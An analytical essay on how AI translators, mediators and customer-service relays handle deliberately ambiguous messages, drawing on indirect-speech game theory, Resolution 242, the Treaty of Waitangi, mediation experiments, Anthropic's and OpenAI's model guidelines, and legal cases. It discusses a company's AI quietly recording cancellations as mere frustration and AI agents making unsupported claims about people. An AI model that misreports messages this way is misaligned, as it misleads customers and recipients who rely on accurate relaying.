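### Why people leave things open

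Speakers are often ambiguous to be polite. In an example from *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals*, a friend says "You don't look happy" because "You look sad" might sound blunt or hurtful. An AI that relays this as "You look sad" probably gets the meaning right but makes the friend sound ruder.

Some speakers want to be able to deny what they meant. Negotiators also want to be able to change position. A seller who says "very difficult" instead of "no" can make a deal later without having to back down.

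When diplomats can't agree on substance, they sometimes choose wording that each government can read in its own way and leave the dispute for later. People call this constructive ambiguity, a term usually credited to Henry Kissinger.

### A model of the veiled bribe

In *The logic of indirect speech* (2008), Pinker, Nowak and Lee use game theory to explain why hinting can be rational. A driver who has run a red light wonders whether to bribe the police officer, who may or may not be honest. The driver can say nothing, offer $50 openly, or suggest that it might be best "to take care of it here".

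| The driver's choice | Dishonest officer | Honest officer |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | Ticket | Ticket |
| Offer a bribe openly | Goes free for the price of the bribe | Arrest |
| Hint at a bribe | Goes free for the price of the bribe | Ticket |

Let $q$ be the proportion of honest officers, and let $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the costs of the bribe, the ticket and an arrest. A remark has a degree of directness $d$. $L_h(d)$ is the probability that an honest officer treats it as a bribe and makes an arrest, and $L_c(d)$ is the probability that a corrupt one takes the money. The driver's expected cost is

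$$y=q\,[c_2L_h(d)+c_1(1-L_h(d))]+(1-q)\,[c_0L_c(d)+c_1(1-L_c(d))]$$

Suppose half the officers are honest, the bribe is 50, the ticket is 200 and an arrest is as bad as losing 2,000. Saying nothing costs 200. An open offer costs $0.5\times2000+0.5\times50=1025$ on average. A hint costs $0.5\times200+0.5\times50=125$ on average if every corrupt officer accepts it and no honest officer acts on it.

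The hint works only because honest and dishonest officers react to it differently. An honest officer may understand it but doubt that a court would convict the driver. If both kinds of officer reacted alike, in proportion to how direct the remark was, hinting would never be the best choice. In that case, with these costs, the driver should offer a bribe openly if fewer than about 8 percent of officers were honest, and otherwise keep quiet.

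An interpreter who turned the hint into an open offer would raise the driver's expected cost from 125 to 1,025. People in more sympathetic situations face similar choices, such as someone sounding out a rival company about a job. If their contact might repeat the conversation to their boss, they can safely say "I'd love to hear what your team is planning" but not "I want to leave my job."

Pinker and colleagues extend the model to situations where the only penalty is embarrassment, such as bribing a head waiter for a table. They also ask why people hint even when everyone understands. If Harry invites Sally up to see his etchings and she declines, both know what he meant. But Sally can think Harry believes she missed the hint, and Harry can think Sally believes he didn't realize she was turning him down. They lack common knowledge, which would require each to know that the other knows, and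 so on without end. This lets them stay friends, which would be much harder after an explicit proposal.

Flagging intentional ambiguity can weaken the speaker's deniability. The note "this may be an invitation to bribe you" leaves the interpretation open, but it puts the awkward reading on record. Even a milder note that a seller may be declining politely reduces the seller's deniability somewhat. If the buyer comes from a more direct culture, the AI can explain before the negotiation starts that people in this trade often avoid saying no. This informs the buyer without commenting on any particular message.

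### How much the model explains

In *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, Lee and Pinker describe a speaker who seeks deniability when unsure whether the listener is cooperative or antagonistic. Much everyday indirectness doesn't fit this description, because people also make indirect requests when they have no antagonism to fear, such as when asking for the guacamole. Pinker and colleagues say that people do this to avoid sounding bossy. *The alignment model of indirect communication* starts from people's need to share opinions without damaging a relationship. On that account, someone might call a film "interesting" to find out what a friend thought before saying more.

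Another difficulty is that hints don't always protect the speaker. *Communication and deniability* points out that people can in theory always deny an implied meaning, but some denials are far more credible than others. Pinker and colleagues reply that a denial only needs to be possible, not plausible. This makes the theory harder to test, since almost any indirect remark allows some denial. They do make testable predictions, for example that people's choice of wording should depend on the size of the penalties and the proportion of honest officers.

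An intermediary doesn't have to settle this debate, because replacing "That would be very difficult" with "No" would defeat the seller's purpose, whether that was to be tactful, keep options open or avoid blame.

### Resolution 242

In November 1967, five months after the Six-Day War, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 242*. Its principles for peace include the withdrawal of Israeli forces "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text has neither "the" nor "all" before "territories".

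*Security Council Resolution 242 at Twenty Five* quotes the French version, which reads *des territoires occupés*. *Des* combines "from" and "the", so the phrase means "from the occupied territories". *De territoires occupés* would have suggested only some of them. A translator working into French therefore had to choose between the two meanings, much as one working into Russian has to choose the sex of Jakobson's worker.

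According to Lynk's *Conceived in Law*, people have since debated whether the resolution requires a complete withdrawal, allows minor border changes, or lets Israel keep some of the land. George Brown, the British foreign secretary at the time, later wrote that the resolution could not have passed with either "the" or "all" in it. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, recalled wanting the point "left a little vague".

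The speeches at the vote show that governments agreed on the words but disagreed about their meaning. McHugo's *Resolution 242* quotes India's delegate, who understood the text to require withdrawal from all the territories, and the Soviet delegate, who voted for it on that understanding. Israel's foreign minister said that any word missing from the text had been left out deliberately. Lord Caradon, the British sponsor, accepted that the delegations had their own interpretations but told them that only the resolution itself would bind them.

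McHugo argues that the English was never really ambiguous. If a sign reads "Dogs must be kept on the lead near ponds in the park", nobody concludes that it covers only some dogs. The resolution also protects navigation "through international waterways in the area", which nobody takes to mean only some waterways, even though the word "all" is missing. By McHugo's count, ten of the council's fifteen members indicated that Israel had no right to keep any of the land, and none of the other five openly supported the narrower reading.

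The main counterargument is that the council had drafts containing "all" and adopted one without it. McHugo replies that a change of wording during negotiations can't make a text unclear if its meaning is clear in context. If he is right, the French text has the same meaning as the English. If the omission left the extent of withdrawal for later negotiation, the French text settles a question that the English leaves open. A translator couldn't choose between *des* and *de* without appearing to take a side.

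The UN's German translation of the resolution reads *aus (den) Gebieten*, "from (the) territories", with a footnote giving the English and French wording. A German reader can see both readings and where the difference comes from. The wording is clumsy, and an interpreter would struggle to say it aloud, but it adds no new claim about what the council decided.

It is harder to say whether the ambiguity was worthwhile. The resolution became a basis for the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, but its withdrawal clause is still disputed. McHugo warns that a text that didn't settle which territories Israel could keep would be "a recipe for conflict". But if Brown was right, there would have been no resolution in 1967 without the ambiguity.

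### Two versions of the Treaty of Waitangi

In 1840, representatives of the British Crown and Māori chiefs signed a treaty that the missionary Henry Williams and his son had translated into Māori overnight. In the English version, the chiefs gave up "sovereignty" and were promised possession of their lands. In the Māori version, they gave up *kāwanatanga*, a word formed from "governor" that is closer to "government", and were promised *te tino rangatiratanga*, roughly full chieftainship.

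More than 500 chiefs signed, nearly all on Māori-language copies. In 2014 the Waitangi Tribunal, a permanent commission of inquiry, concluded that the chiefs who signed in February 1840 had not ceded sovereignty.

Constructive ambiguity can help two parties only if both know that a point has been left open. The diplomats of 1967 knew that they disagreed and could read each other's texts. The treaty didn't meet this condition, because most of the chiefs couldn't read the English version and had no way of knowing that the Crown had a different agreement in mind. Historians disagree about whether Williams chose the weaker word on purpose, but the effect on the chiefs was the same either way.

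### How to keep an ambiguity

The simplest method is to find a phrase that is ambiguous in the same way. A French interpreter can relay the seller's answer as *Ce serait très difficile*, which could also be a refusal or an invitation to bargain. The match is rarely perfect, because a phrase that sounds tentative in one language may sound final in another.

The intermediary can also quote the original beside the translation, or add a note that the wording is ambiguous, such as "The English could mean all the territories or only some of them." A note is the clearest method, but it draws attention to an ambiguity that some speakers hoped would go unnoticed.

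When the target language has no open phrase, the intermediary should first try rewording the sentence to avoid the choice. For example, it can avoid choosing between *tu* and *vous* by turning "Could you send the invoice?" into "Would it be possible to have the invoice?" If that fails, it can give both forms, as the German translators did. If a sentence with both forms would be unreadable or impossible to say, it has to choose one and state that the language required a choice.

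To handle intended ambiguity well, an AI has to be able to tell it from carelessness. A seller who gives the price to the cent and the delivery time to the hour, but promises repairs "within a reasonable time", has probably left the repair time open on purpose. Someone who answers a direct question with a general remark is probably being vague on purpose too, as is a committee that has kept an ambiguous phrase through six drafts. An ambiguous "next Friday" in a hurried email is more likely to be careless.

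### When vagueness harms the recipient

One objection to keeping an ambiguity is that it can harm the recipient. Suppose a surgeon tells a patient through an AI interpreter, "We might take a bit more if we find anything." The patient may picture a slightly longer scar when the surgeon means removing an ovary. An equally ambiguous translation would leave the patient as likely to misunderstand as an English speaker, and people can't properly consent to an operation they have misunderstood. The surgeon has no good reason to be vague, so the AI should ask the surgeon what "a bit more" could include. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* also warns that polite wording can risk misunderstandings when the stakes are high.

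Parties to a contract may agree on "reasonable notice" because they can't foresee every situation, and a translator who wrote "thirty days" would change the deal. But a tenant may assume that the contract defines "reasonable" somewhere. The AI can keep the phrase and add that the contract gives no number of days, which protects the tenant without changing what the landlord offered.

Speakers can also use ambiguous wording to mislead. A seller might write that a heater was "tested to European standards", hoping the buyer will assume it passed. A faithful intermediary has to keep the word "tested", since writing "passed" would help the seller mislead the buyer and writing "failed" would be a guess. Whether the intermediary should also warn the buyer depends on whom it works for.

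The objection is therefore strongest when the recipient has a right to a clear answer, as a patient does, or can't tell that the message is ambiguous. It is much weaker between two experienced negotiators, who expect each other to hold things back and can ask questions when they want to know more.

### When a question gives something away

Asking for clarification can also damage a speaker's position. Pinker and colleagues mention incriminating questions, where one answer is damaging, the other is a lie, and refusing to answer reveals that those were the choices. Suppose a seller writes, "I'd be reluctant to go below 50", and the AI asks, "Is 50 your lowest price?" If the seller says no, the AI knows there is room to bargain. If the seller says yes, that may be untrue, and it commits the seller to a price that had been flexible. If the seller doesn't reply, that suggests the answer is no.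 If the AI also tells the buyer about the question, as medical interpreters' rules would require, the buyer can draw the same conclusions.

Even if the AI keeps the answer secret, the buyer may later ask whether the seller would take 45, and the AI would then have to reveal what it knows, lie or refuse to answer. Pinker has written about "rational ignorance", in which people choose not to know something relevant to their interests. An intermediary has a similar reason not to learn a seller's lowest price unless it needs to.

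The AI can more safely ask about the wording than about the position. "Shall I send this as written?" lets the seller keep the sentence vague without explaining why. The AI can ask both sides this question before sending each message about price, and tell them at the start that it will, so that the buyer can't learn anything from a particular question. Questions about plain facts need less caution. For example, asking whether "50" means American or Canadian dollars shouldn't reveal how low the seller would go.

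### Why a noisy mediator can improve communication

Some results in game theory seem to support an intermediary that blurs messages itself. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) shows that adding random errors to a channel can leave both parties better off.

Suppose a supplier knows how many units a shop can sell, $\theta$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The shop wants to order exactly $\theta$, but the supplier wants it to order $\theta+0.1$. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual order and the order it wanted. If the shop believed precise figures, the supplier would exaggerate them, so the shop can't trust them.

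The two can still communicate roughly. In the best outcome without errors, the supplier reports "low" when demand is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The shop then orders the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A supplier who sees demand of exactly 0.3 wants an order of 0.4, halfway between those two orders, and so has no reason to prefer either message. The shop's average loss is 0.0308.

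Now suppose the channel replaces one message in 126 with a random one. Blume and colleagues construct an outcome with three reports, for demand from 0 to 0.04, from 0.04 to 0.32, and from 0.32 to 1. Every error looks like the lowest report. A shop that receives this report knows it may be an error, so it orders 0.10 instead of 0.02, the middle of the lowest range. Suppliers with very low demand now get an order closer to the one they want, so they are less tempted to exaggerate, and reports can be more detailed. The added detail reduces the shop's loss by 0.0028 on average, and the errors add about 0.0020, so its loss falls to 0.0300. The supplier gains as much as the shop.

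Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) work out the best possible mediator for this setting in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*. This mediator groups the informed party's reports into ranges and partly randomises what it recommends. A mediator that only relayed or censored messages would add nothing, because the informed party could do that alone. Even the best mediator beats direct talks only when the gap between what the parties want is between 1/8 and 1/2. In the supplier's case the gap is 1/10, so a longer conversation could work as well as the best mediator.

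These results don't justify an interpreter distorting messages. The shop orders 0.10 because it knows how often errors occur and what they look like. If an interpreter secretly changed messages, the shop would trust them and order the wrong amount. The mediator must also be neutral, follow a fixed rule, and know how far apart the parties' interests are. The gain is only an average, so a shop with demand of 0.9 will sometimes receive an error and order 0.10, which might be tolerable for stock but not for a drug dose.

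Messages in the model also get their meaning only from the two sides' strategies, and Blume and colleagues acknowledge that honesty is hard to define in such a setting. In ordinary language, by contrast, a seller who offers 50 units has made a definite offer, and an intermediary that relays 70 has misquoted it.

The theory has also had mixed success with real people. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) had pairs of participants divide a resource, knowing that a fight would shrink it and favour the stronger player. Each player knew only their own strength. Players either sent messages to each other or reported confidentially to a computer mediator, whose rule the researchers had announced. The mediator sometimes made no recommendation, to discourage weak players from claiming to be strong. It also worded its recommendations so that players couldn't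 always tell how strong their opponent was.

People were more honest with the mediator, but they didn't reach peaceful agreements more often. In theory, the best outcome depends on everyone being truthful. If there are even a few lies, some players do better by rejecting a recommendation, and mistakes that only slightly reduce each player's payoff can still cause many fights. Casella and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Blume and others in which a mediator that garbled messages did bring moderate gains. The finding that people admit more in confidence is probably more useful for AI intermediaries, because it means they also have more to leak.

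### What AI mediators do with people's words

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested mediators in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer believed it was the wrong jersey and wanted a refund, the seller blamed the buyer for misreading the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. 164 people played the seller, and GPT-4o played every buyer. Some disputes had no mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had an AI mediator that used GPT-5 to write its messages. The mediators could see what each side cared about most.

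| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes ending without agreement | 47% | 58% | 54% |
| Chances to speak that the mediator used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | 7% | – |

The differences in the first row were not statistically significant. Sellers' negative emotion, which another model scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.24 before the AI's messages to 0.18 after them. It didn't fall significantly with a human mediator. When the two sides' priorities differed widely, the AI also seemed to help them find better deals, but this result was only marginally significant.

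The AI's messages restated and reframed what people wanted. One began, "I'm hearing Buyer wants a full or partial refund", listed the seller's wishes, and then offered two possible deals. Turning competing demands into options may be part of why sellers calmed down. Hale and Gratch didn't measure whether the restatements were accurate, so the study can't show how often the AI made a position sound firmer or softer than it was.

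This happened with a human mediator in the same study. The buyer had demanded a partial refund, an apology and the removal of the seller's review. The mediator asked the seller to consider a refund if the buyer returned the jersey. The seller agreed to a full refund on that condition, and the buyer agreed to the return. But the talks collapsed over the apology, which the mediator had left out of the question.

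In that chat, the buyer could see the mediator's question and correct it. If a relay had delivered the same question as the buyer's own message, the seller would have believed the buyer had offered to return the jersey. An intermediary that wants to suggest a deal should therefore do so in its own name, and the same applies to calming people down. A mediator can ask an angry seller to reconsider, but if a relay turns "I don't negotiate with customers like this" into "The seller would prefer to pause", the buyer won't realise that the deal is close to failing.

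Experiments with simulated parties avoid some of the cost of recruiting people. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), language models act out mediations based on real disputes. Researchers can use such simulations to compare many strategies, but not to find out whether a real person would think the mediator misrepresented what they meant.

The risk of reframing is greater when the parties can't see what the AI writes about them. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) presents an AI that talks privately with each negotiator before they meet and can prepare a report for a mediator. If a negotiator tells it, "I might live with a partial refund", and the report reads "will accept a partial refund", the mediator will begin the talks wrongly believing that the negotiator has agreed to one.

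## Whom the intermediary works for

A broadband customer whose connection has failed three times in a month writes, "I want this sorted or I'm done." The customer may be cancelling, threatening to cancel, or just fed up. An AI relays the message to the company. How it should handle the ambiguity depends partly on its principals, the parties it acts for.

| Arrangement | Whom the AI acts for | What it should do with the message |
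|---|---|---|
| An independent dispute service | Both parties equally | Relay the words as written, and ask only the kind of question it would ask either side |
| The customer's own assistant | The customer | Ask the customer privately what they want, then send the wording they choose |
| The company's support system | The company | Pass on the original words, and check with the customer before deciding whether this is a cancellation |

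The dispute service has to be careful even when flagging ambiguity, which is usually the cautious choice. If it notes that the customer may only be frustrated, it suggests to the company that a small offer will do. If it notes that the customer may be about to leave, it suggests that the company should offer more. The service can test its neutrality by considering whether it would have added a similar note if the company had sent the vague message. An intermediary should apply the same test when one side pays for it, as companies often do for dispute services and hospitals do for interpreters.

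The customer's own assistant can take the customer's side. It can point out that leaving now would mean paying an exit fee, or that the company may offer a discount if the threat to leave stays vague. It still can't invent a cheaper offer from a rival.

A customer using the company's system has no intermediary of their own. They type a complaint into a chat window, and the staff may see only the note the AI writes. The customer expects the company's AI to deliver the complaint, though not to bargain on their behalf.

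### Anthropic's translator example

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, and uses translation as an example. When Claude translates for someone, that person is a principal and the other party to the conversation is not. Claude should still care about the other party's wellbeing. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side "but without representing their interests".

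Suppose a tourist uses Claude to rent a flat, and the landlord says, "You get the deposit back after you leave." That could mean the same day or a month later. Claude can translate the sentence, tell the tourist that the timing is unclear and suggest asking for a date. If the tourist says, "We might stay longer," Claude doesn't have to point out to the landlord that this isn't a commitment. But honesty seems to rule out translating it as "We'll probably stay longer" to help the tourist get a better price.

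Claude can relay the landlord's words accurately without representing the landlord's interests. The landlord depends on this accuracy as much as the tourist does, and may assume that any translator is impartial, as medical and court interpreters have to be. Claude should therefore say at the start that it is the tourist's assistant, especially if it will give advice as well as translate.

The example leaves open whom Claude works for when two people put one phone on a table and both seek the translation. Under the constitution, people's roles in the conversation determine whether they are users, so there is a good case for treating both as principals. But Claude can't advise each on how to get the better of the other. The obvious solution is to translate for both and give neither bargaining advice, although this is an inference from the constitution, not a rule in it. Askell and colleagues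 tell Claude to use discernment when roles are ambiguous, and say that Anthropic will likely provide more detailed guidance on such settings.

A hospital's translation tablet raises the same problem and adds a third party, the hospital. Anthropic calls the hospital an operator, meaning a business that builds a service on Claude and normally gets more trust than the service's users. If the doctor holds the tablet, Claude could easily treat the doctor as its user and the patient as an outsider. The hospital can prevent this by stating in its instructions that Claude is translating for both.

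The constitution also tells Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what its principals want, and to ask when there is "genuine ambiguity". This guidance applies better to unclear instructions than to unclear messages. The tourist who says "We might stay longer" has clearly instructed Claude to translate the sentence, even though the sentence itself is vague.

### What OpenAI's Model Spec says

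OpenAI published a new version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The Spec also warns against taking this too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage saying that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases people didn't foresee, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own.

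A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec covers the use of context, such as earlier conversations and files. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, summarises several of the section's principles. The table separates what the two articles report from what one might infer about relaying.

| What the Spec tells the model to do | What this suggests for an intermediary |
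|---|---|
| Don't treat a prediction of what the user may decide as a decision already made | Don't report a cancellation because the customer will probably cancel |
| Distinguish what the user said from what the model concluded | Keep "I'm done" separate from the note "customer wants to leave" |
| When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, state the assumption or ask, and don't decide silently | Avoid silent resolution when the reading affects money, health or a contract |
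| Don't let preferences inferred from context override explicit instructions | Relay "the 18th" even if this supplier has always delivered on the 11th |

The right-hand column is only an inference because these principles cover what a user wants from the model, not what the model owes a recipient whose interests conflict with the user's. The Spec's value of care comes closest to addressing that. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it as attending to the circumstances of those affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. A wrong date clearly affects a recipient, but this wording is too general to determine whether the model should warn a buyer about the seller's vague promise.

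The version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier already recommended asking clarifying questions where an action depends on assumptions about the user's goals. It gave the example of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files.

The new Spec's example of the third principle in the table is an AI that pays bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed. This is an easy case, since asking is little trouble and a fraudulent payment could lose a lot of money. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples are this easy and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The broadband message is harder because the company that deploys the AI may lose money if the AI asks.

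When a company uses an AI system to handle customer complaints, the company is the developer and the customer is the user. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which models follow applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Developers rank above users, so the company has considerable control over how the system does this. KIberblick notes OpenAI's warning that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, so a developer would have to test whether a model actually asks for clarification.

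### "I want this sorted or I'm done"

Suppose the company's system receives this message and has to fill in a form for the staff. It has three plausible readings.

| Reading | What the staff would do | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| The customer is cancelling | Close the account | Loses the monthly fee |
| The customer will cancel if the fault continues | Repair the line and perhaps offer a discount | Pays for the discount, may keep the customer |
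| The customer is frustrated | Repair the line | Keeps the fee and pays no discount |

The company gains most in the short run if the system writes "Customer frustrated, wants connection repaired." This note would be true on all three readings, so the omission is hard to notice.

The gain adds up over many customers. If 1,000 people send messages like this and 150 of them mean to cancel, treating them all as frustrated brings in an extra month's fees from those 150, or 6,000 dollars at 40 dollars a month. These figures are invented, but companies do profit from making it hard to leave. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay 2.5 billion dollars to settle claims by the US Federal Trade Commission that it had signed people up for its Prime service without proper consent and made cancelling difficult.

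This can happen without anyone intending it. A company might try two versions of the AI's instructions and keep the one that leads to fewer cancellations. That version may be better at calming people down, or it may be worse at recognising when they want to cancel. The company can't tell which if it looks only at the number of cancellations.

The bias can also favor cancellation. If the customer would owe a large exit fee, or has an old contract at a very low price, the company may benefit from reading "I'm done" as a cancellation. A safeguard that only makes cancelling easier would not protect this customer.

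The system should start with whatever is right under every interpretation of the customer's message. The connection needs repairing whether or not the customer leaves later, so the system can book an engineer at once. Then it can ask, "Do you want to cancel now, cancel only if we can't fix this, or keep your account?" If the customer chooses the second option, it should ask how long they are willing to wait.

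If the customer doesn't answer, the account should probably stay open, because closing it might lose them their phone number or cut off a connection they need to work from home. But the company should keep the date of the original message. If the customer later explains that they meant to cancel, the company can backdate the cancellation and refund the fees, so that it gains nothing from having guessed in its own favour.

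Several disclosures could help, but they don't all solve the same problem. A general notice that AI can make mistakes does almost nothing, because a customer who reads it still won't know that the company's staff expect them to stay. Showing staff the customer's original words helps an honest employee correct the note, but it protects the customer little if the employee's bonus depends on keeping customers.

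The most useful disclosure goes to the customer: "I've reported a fault and booked an engineer. I have not cancelled your account. To cancel, reply 'cancel'." Only the customer knows what they meant, and this message tells them how the system interpreted their request before acting on it. Similarly, a customer who wanted a repair but sees "I've cancelled your account" can object before the engineer disconnects the line.

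The company could also disclose its interest, for example by writing, "We earn more if you stay." This is honest, but it may not make the customer any safer. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), people estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who earned more when the estimates were too high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough. A customer needs to know how the system recorded the message more than why it might have recorded it wrongly.

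An outside auditor could check for bias that no single customer can see. The company would record each ambiguous message and the reading the system chose, and the auditor would ask a sample of customers what they had meant. If the errors mostly favour the company, the system is biased even if each note looks reasonable.

The company might instead instruct its AI to record a cancellation only when a customer uses the word "cancel". Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should generally follow an operator's instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, and avoiding mistaken account closures is such a reason. The constitution also gives users some protections that operators can't override, and a customer's right to know that their account is still open seems a good candidate. Claude could follow the instruction and still tell the customer which word to use.

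Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but accept that rules make more sense when a lack of firm commitments would create incentives that people could exploit. That describes this case well. A rule requiring the system to tell the customer whenever it acts on one reading of an ambiguous message would be easier to check than a general request to treat customers fairly.

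### One shared AI or one for each party

Giving the customer and the company separate AIs can make the two sides worse at working together, although it might seem to remove the conflict of interest because each AI would openly represent one side.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one AI serving a whole group with teams of AIs, one for each user. It tested five current models on 77 scenarios in four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue of software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. In each scenario, the users wanted different things from one limited resource. Teams generally did worse than the shared AI, even when their AIs could message each other.

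The group orders most closely resemble relaying. In each scenario, one user made a specific request, such as to have only a side dish or to pay a larger share of a booking so that the others would pay less. The shared AI honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

In 94 to 99 percent of the team runs that ended in an order, someone had sent the request to the AI that placed the order. But in only 47 to 67 percent of runs did that AI have the request in its context, the text it was working from, when it ordered. In the rest, it placed the order before the message arrived. The AIs honoured 56 to 68 percent of the requests they had received before ordering, and 19 to 36 percent of those they had not.

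Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed team orders with a check that blocked the order until the AI had read its pending messages. With Claude Opus 5, the request was honoured in 73 percent of these reruns, compared with 46 percent of unchanged reruns. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 62 and 30 percent. Letting only a designated lead place the order made almost no difference.

In 58 percent of Opus 5's team runs and 53 percent of Sonnet 5's, at least one AI also made a claim about a person that its information didn't support. Opus 5 itself judged which claims were unsupported, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against human judgements. They also didn't show that these claims caused the worse results.

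In the clinic, GPT-5.6-sol's teams did much worse than the shared AI when an urgent patient gave the details over several calls. The teams booked the patient in time and rebooked the person they displaced in 57 percent of cases, against 93 percent for the shared AI. When the patient gave all the details in one call, the figures were 93 and 97 percent. But better instructions raised Opus 5's teams from 71 to 95 percent across all the clinic scenarios, above the shared AI's 84. Those instructions told the teams to insist on same-day bookings, use information from other callers and book before ending the call.

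These results apply only partly to relaying. The study examined how AIs share out a resource, not how they handle ambiguous messages. Its scenarios also left room for useful compromises, whereas a buyer and a seller arguing over a price have less to gain from each other's success. A group member who gets less than the others might also find a shared AI unacceptable, even if it produces the best result for the group.

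The study does show that having a separate AI for each side creates an extra handover where a clear request can get lost. If a message is ambiguous, each AI may also misread it. If each has a 90 percent chance of preserving the right reading, and their errors are independent, the chance that both do so is 81 percent. The two AIs can avoid much of this by sending the original words along with any interpretation. They should also read all pending messages before accepting an offer, since a seller's AI may have just sent a correction such as "Sorry, I meant the 18th."

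### Confidentiality

The shared AI in *Worse Together* did well partly because it could see every user's request. This access is also the main drawback of a shared AI when the parties are opposed, because a neutral intermediary that knows the lowest price the seller will accept and the highest the buyer will pay can reveal one of them through the way it interprets a message.

When a neutral AI interprets a message for the recipient, it should rely only on information that the recipient also has or that the speaker has agreed to share. Suppose a seller has told the AI in confidence that they need cash by the end of the month. The seller then answers an offer with "That would be very difficult", and the AI adds a note telling the buyer that the seller is probably open to a better offer. The note may be correct, but the AI has used the seller's secret to help the buyer.

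*OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example from the new Model Spec in which a woman asks ChatGPT to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. She mentioned in an earlier conversation that she is pregnant, and the message must not reveal it. KIberblick quotes the more general rule that a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available".

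This can conflict with making a message clear. If the woman asks the AI to tell her colleagues "I can't do the sushi place", they may wonder whether she dislikes sushi, can't get there or can't eat it. The AI may well know the answer, but "She can't eat raw fish at the moment" would let colleagues guess why. The AI should keep the ambiguity, or ask her privately whether she wants to give a reason.

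### Consent to an AI relay

One party chooses the AI intermediary, but the other may not know that it exists. A buyer who receives "We'll deliver on Friday 11 December" from a supplier's address will assume that the supplier typed the date. The buyer needs to know that an AI wrote the message, because otherwise they have no reason to ask for the supplier's original wording.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI, unless this is obvious. Recipients need to know more than that, because a buyer could know that an AI translated a message and still not know that the AI had chosen between two possible dates.

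Consent also covers what happens to the words afterwards. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), callers to several companies' customer service lines complained that Google's AI had listened to their calls without permission. A federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case because the callers had plausibly alleged that Google was able to use the calls for its own purposes. The early ruling didn't decide whether Google had broken the law. But an AI provider that keeps customers' messages to improve its models may count as another listener, and customers should know this before they describe an illness or a debt.

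A hospital patient may agree to an AI interpreter only because nobody has mentioned another option. The hospital should tell the patient in their own language whether a human interpreter is available and how long the wait would be. The patient should also be able to switch later, since a conversation about an appointment time may turn to a cancer diagnosis.

### Who answers for a wrong reading

Companies can't generally avoid responsibility by blaming their AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot wrongly told a passenger that the airline's policy let him apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him. By the same reasoning, a broadband company should be responsible if its system tells staff that a customer is staying when the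 customer has left.

It is harder to decide who should bear the loss when an intermediary misreports one party's message to the other. Courts faced this problem with the telegraph and disagreed. In the English case *Henkel v. Pape* (1870), a buyer ordered three rifles, but the telegraph clerk sent "the" instead of "three". The seller, who expected a larger order, shipped fifty. The court held the buyer liable for only three, because the clerk had authority only to send the message as the buyer had written it.

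In *Ayer v. Western Union* (1887), a seller in Maine offered wooden laths at "two ten net cash", meaning $2.10 per thousand. The telegraph company dropped the word "ten", and the buyer accepted at $2.00. The court held the seller to the lower price, reasoning that the person who chose the telegraph should bear the risk of its mistakes. The seller could then recover the loss from the telegraph company.

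For AI intermediaries, the American approach seems fairer in most cases. A supplier who chooses an AI can pick a better one or tell it to ask about dates, while the buyer can do neither. The argument is weaker if the buyer could have checked the original and knew that an AI had written the date. It doesn't apply to a neutral service that both parties chose, so such a service should state in its terms who pays for a wrong reading.

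The telegraph errors were easy to prove because anyone could compare the message sent with the message received. But if a supplier wrote the ambiguous "next Friday" and the AI relayed "Friday 11 December", the comparison would show that the AI added the date but not whether the date was wrong. The supplier could claim to have meant the 18th after discovering that the 11th was inconvenient. An intermediary that first asks the supplier which date they mean, and keeps the answer, protects both parties against this.

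If the AI keeps the ambiguity, the two parties may have no agreement. In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), two merchants agreed on a sale of cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called *Peerless*. Two ships of that name sailed months apart, and the buyer said he had meant the earlier one. The court found for the buyer, who had refused the cotton from the later ship. Lawyers usually explain the result by saying the two merchants never agreed on the same thing.

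### Rules on human review

In the United States, a 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services requires a qualified human translator to review certain machine translations in health programmes that receive federal money, which include most hospitals. The requirement applies if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity but left the translation requirement in place.

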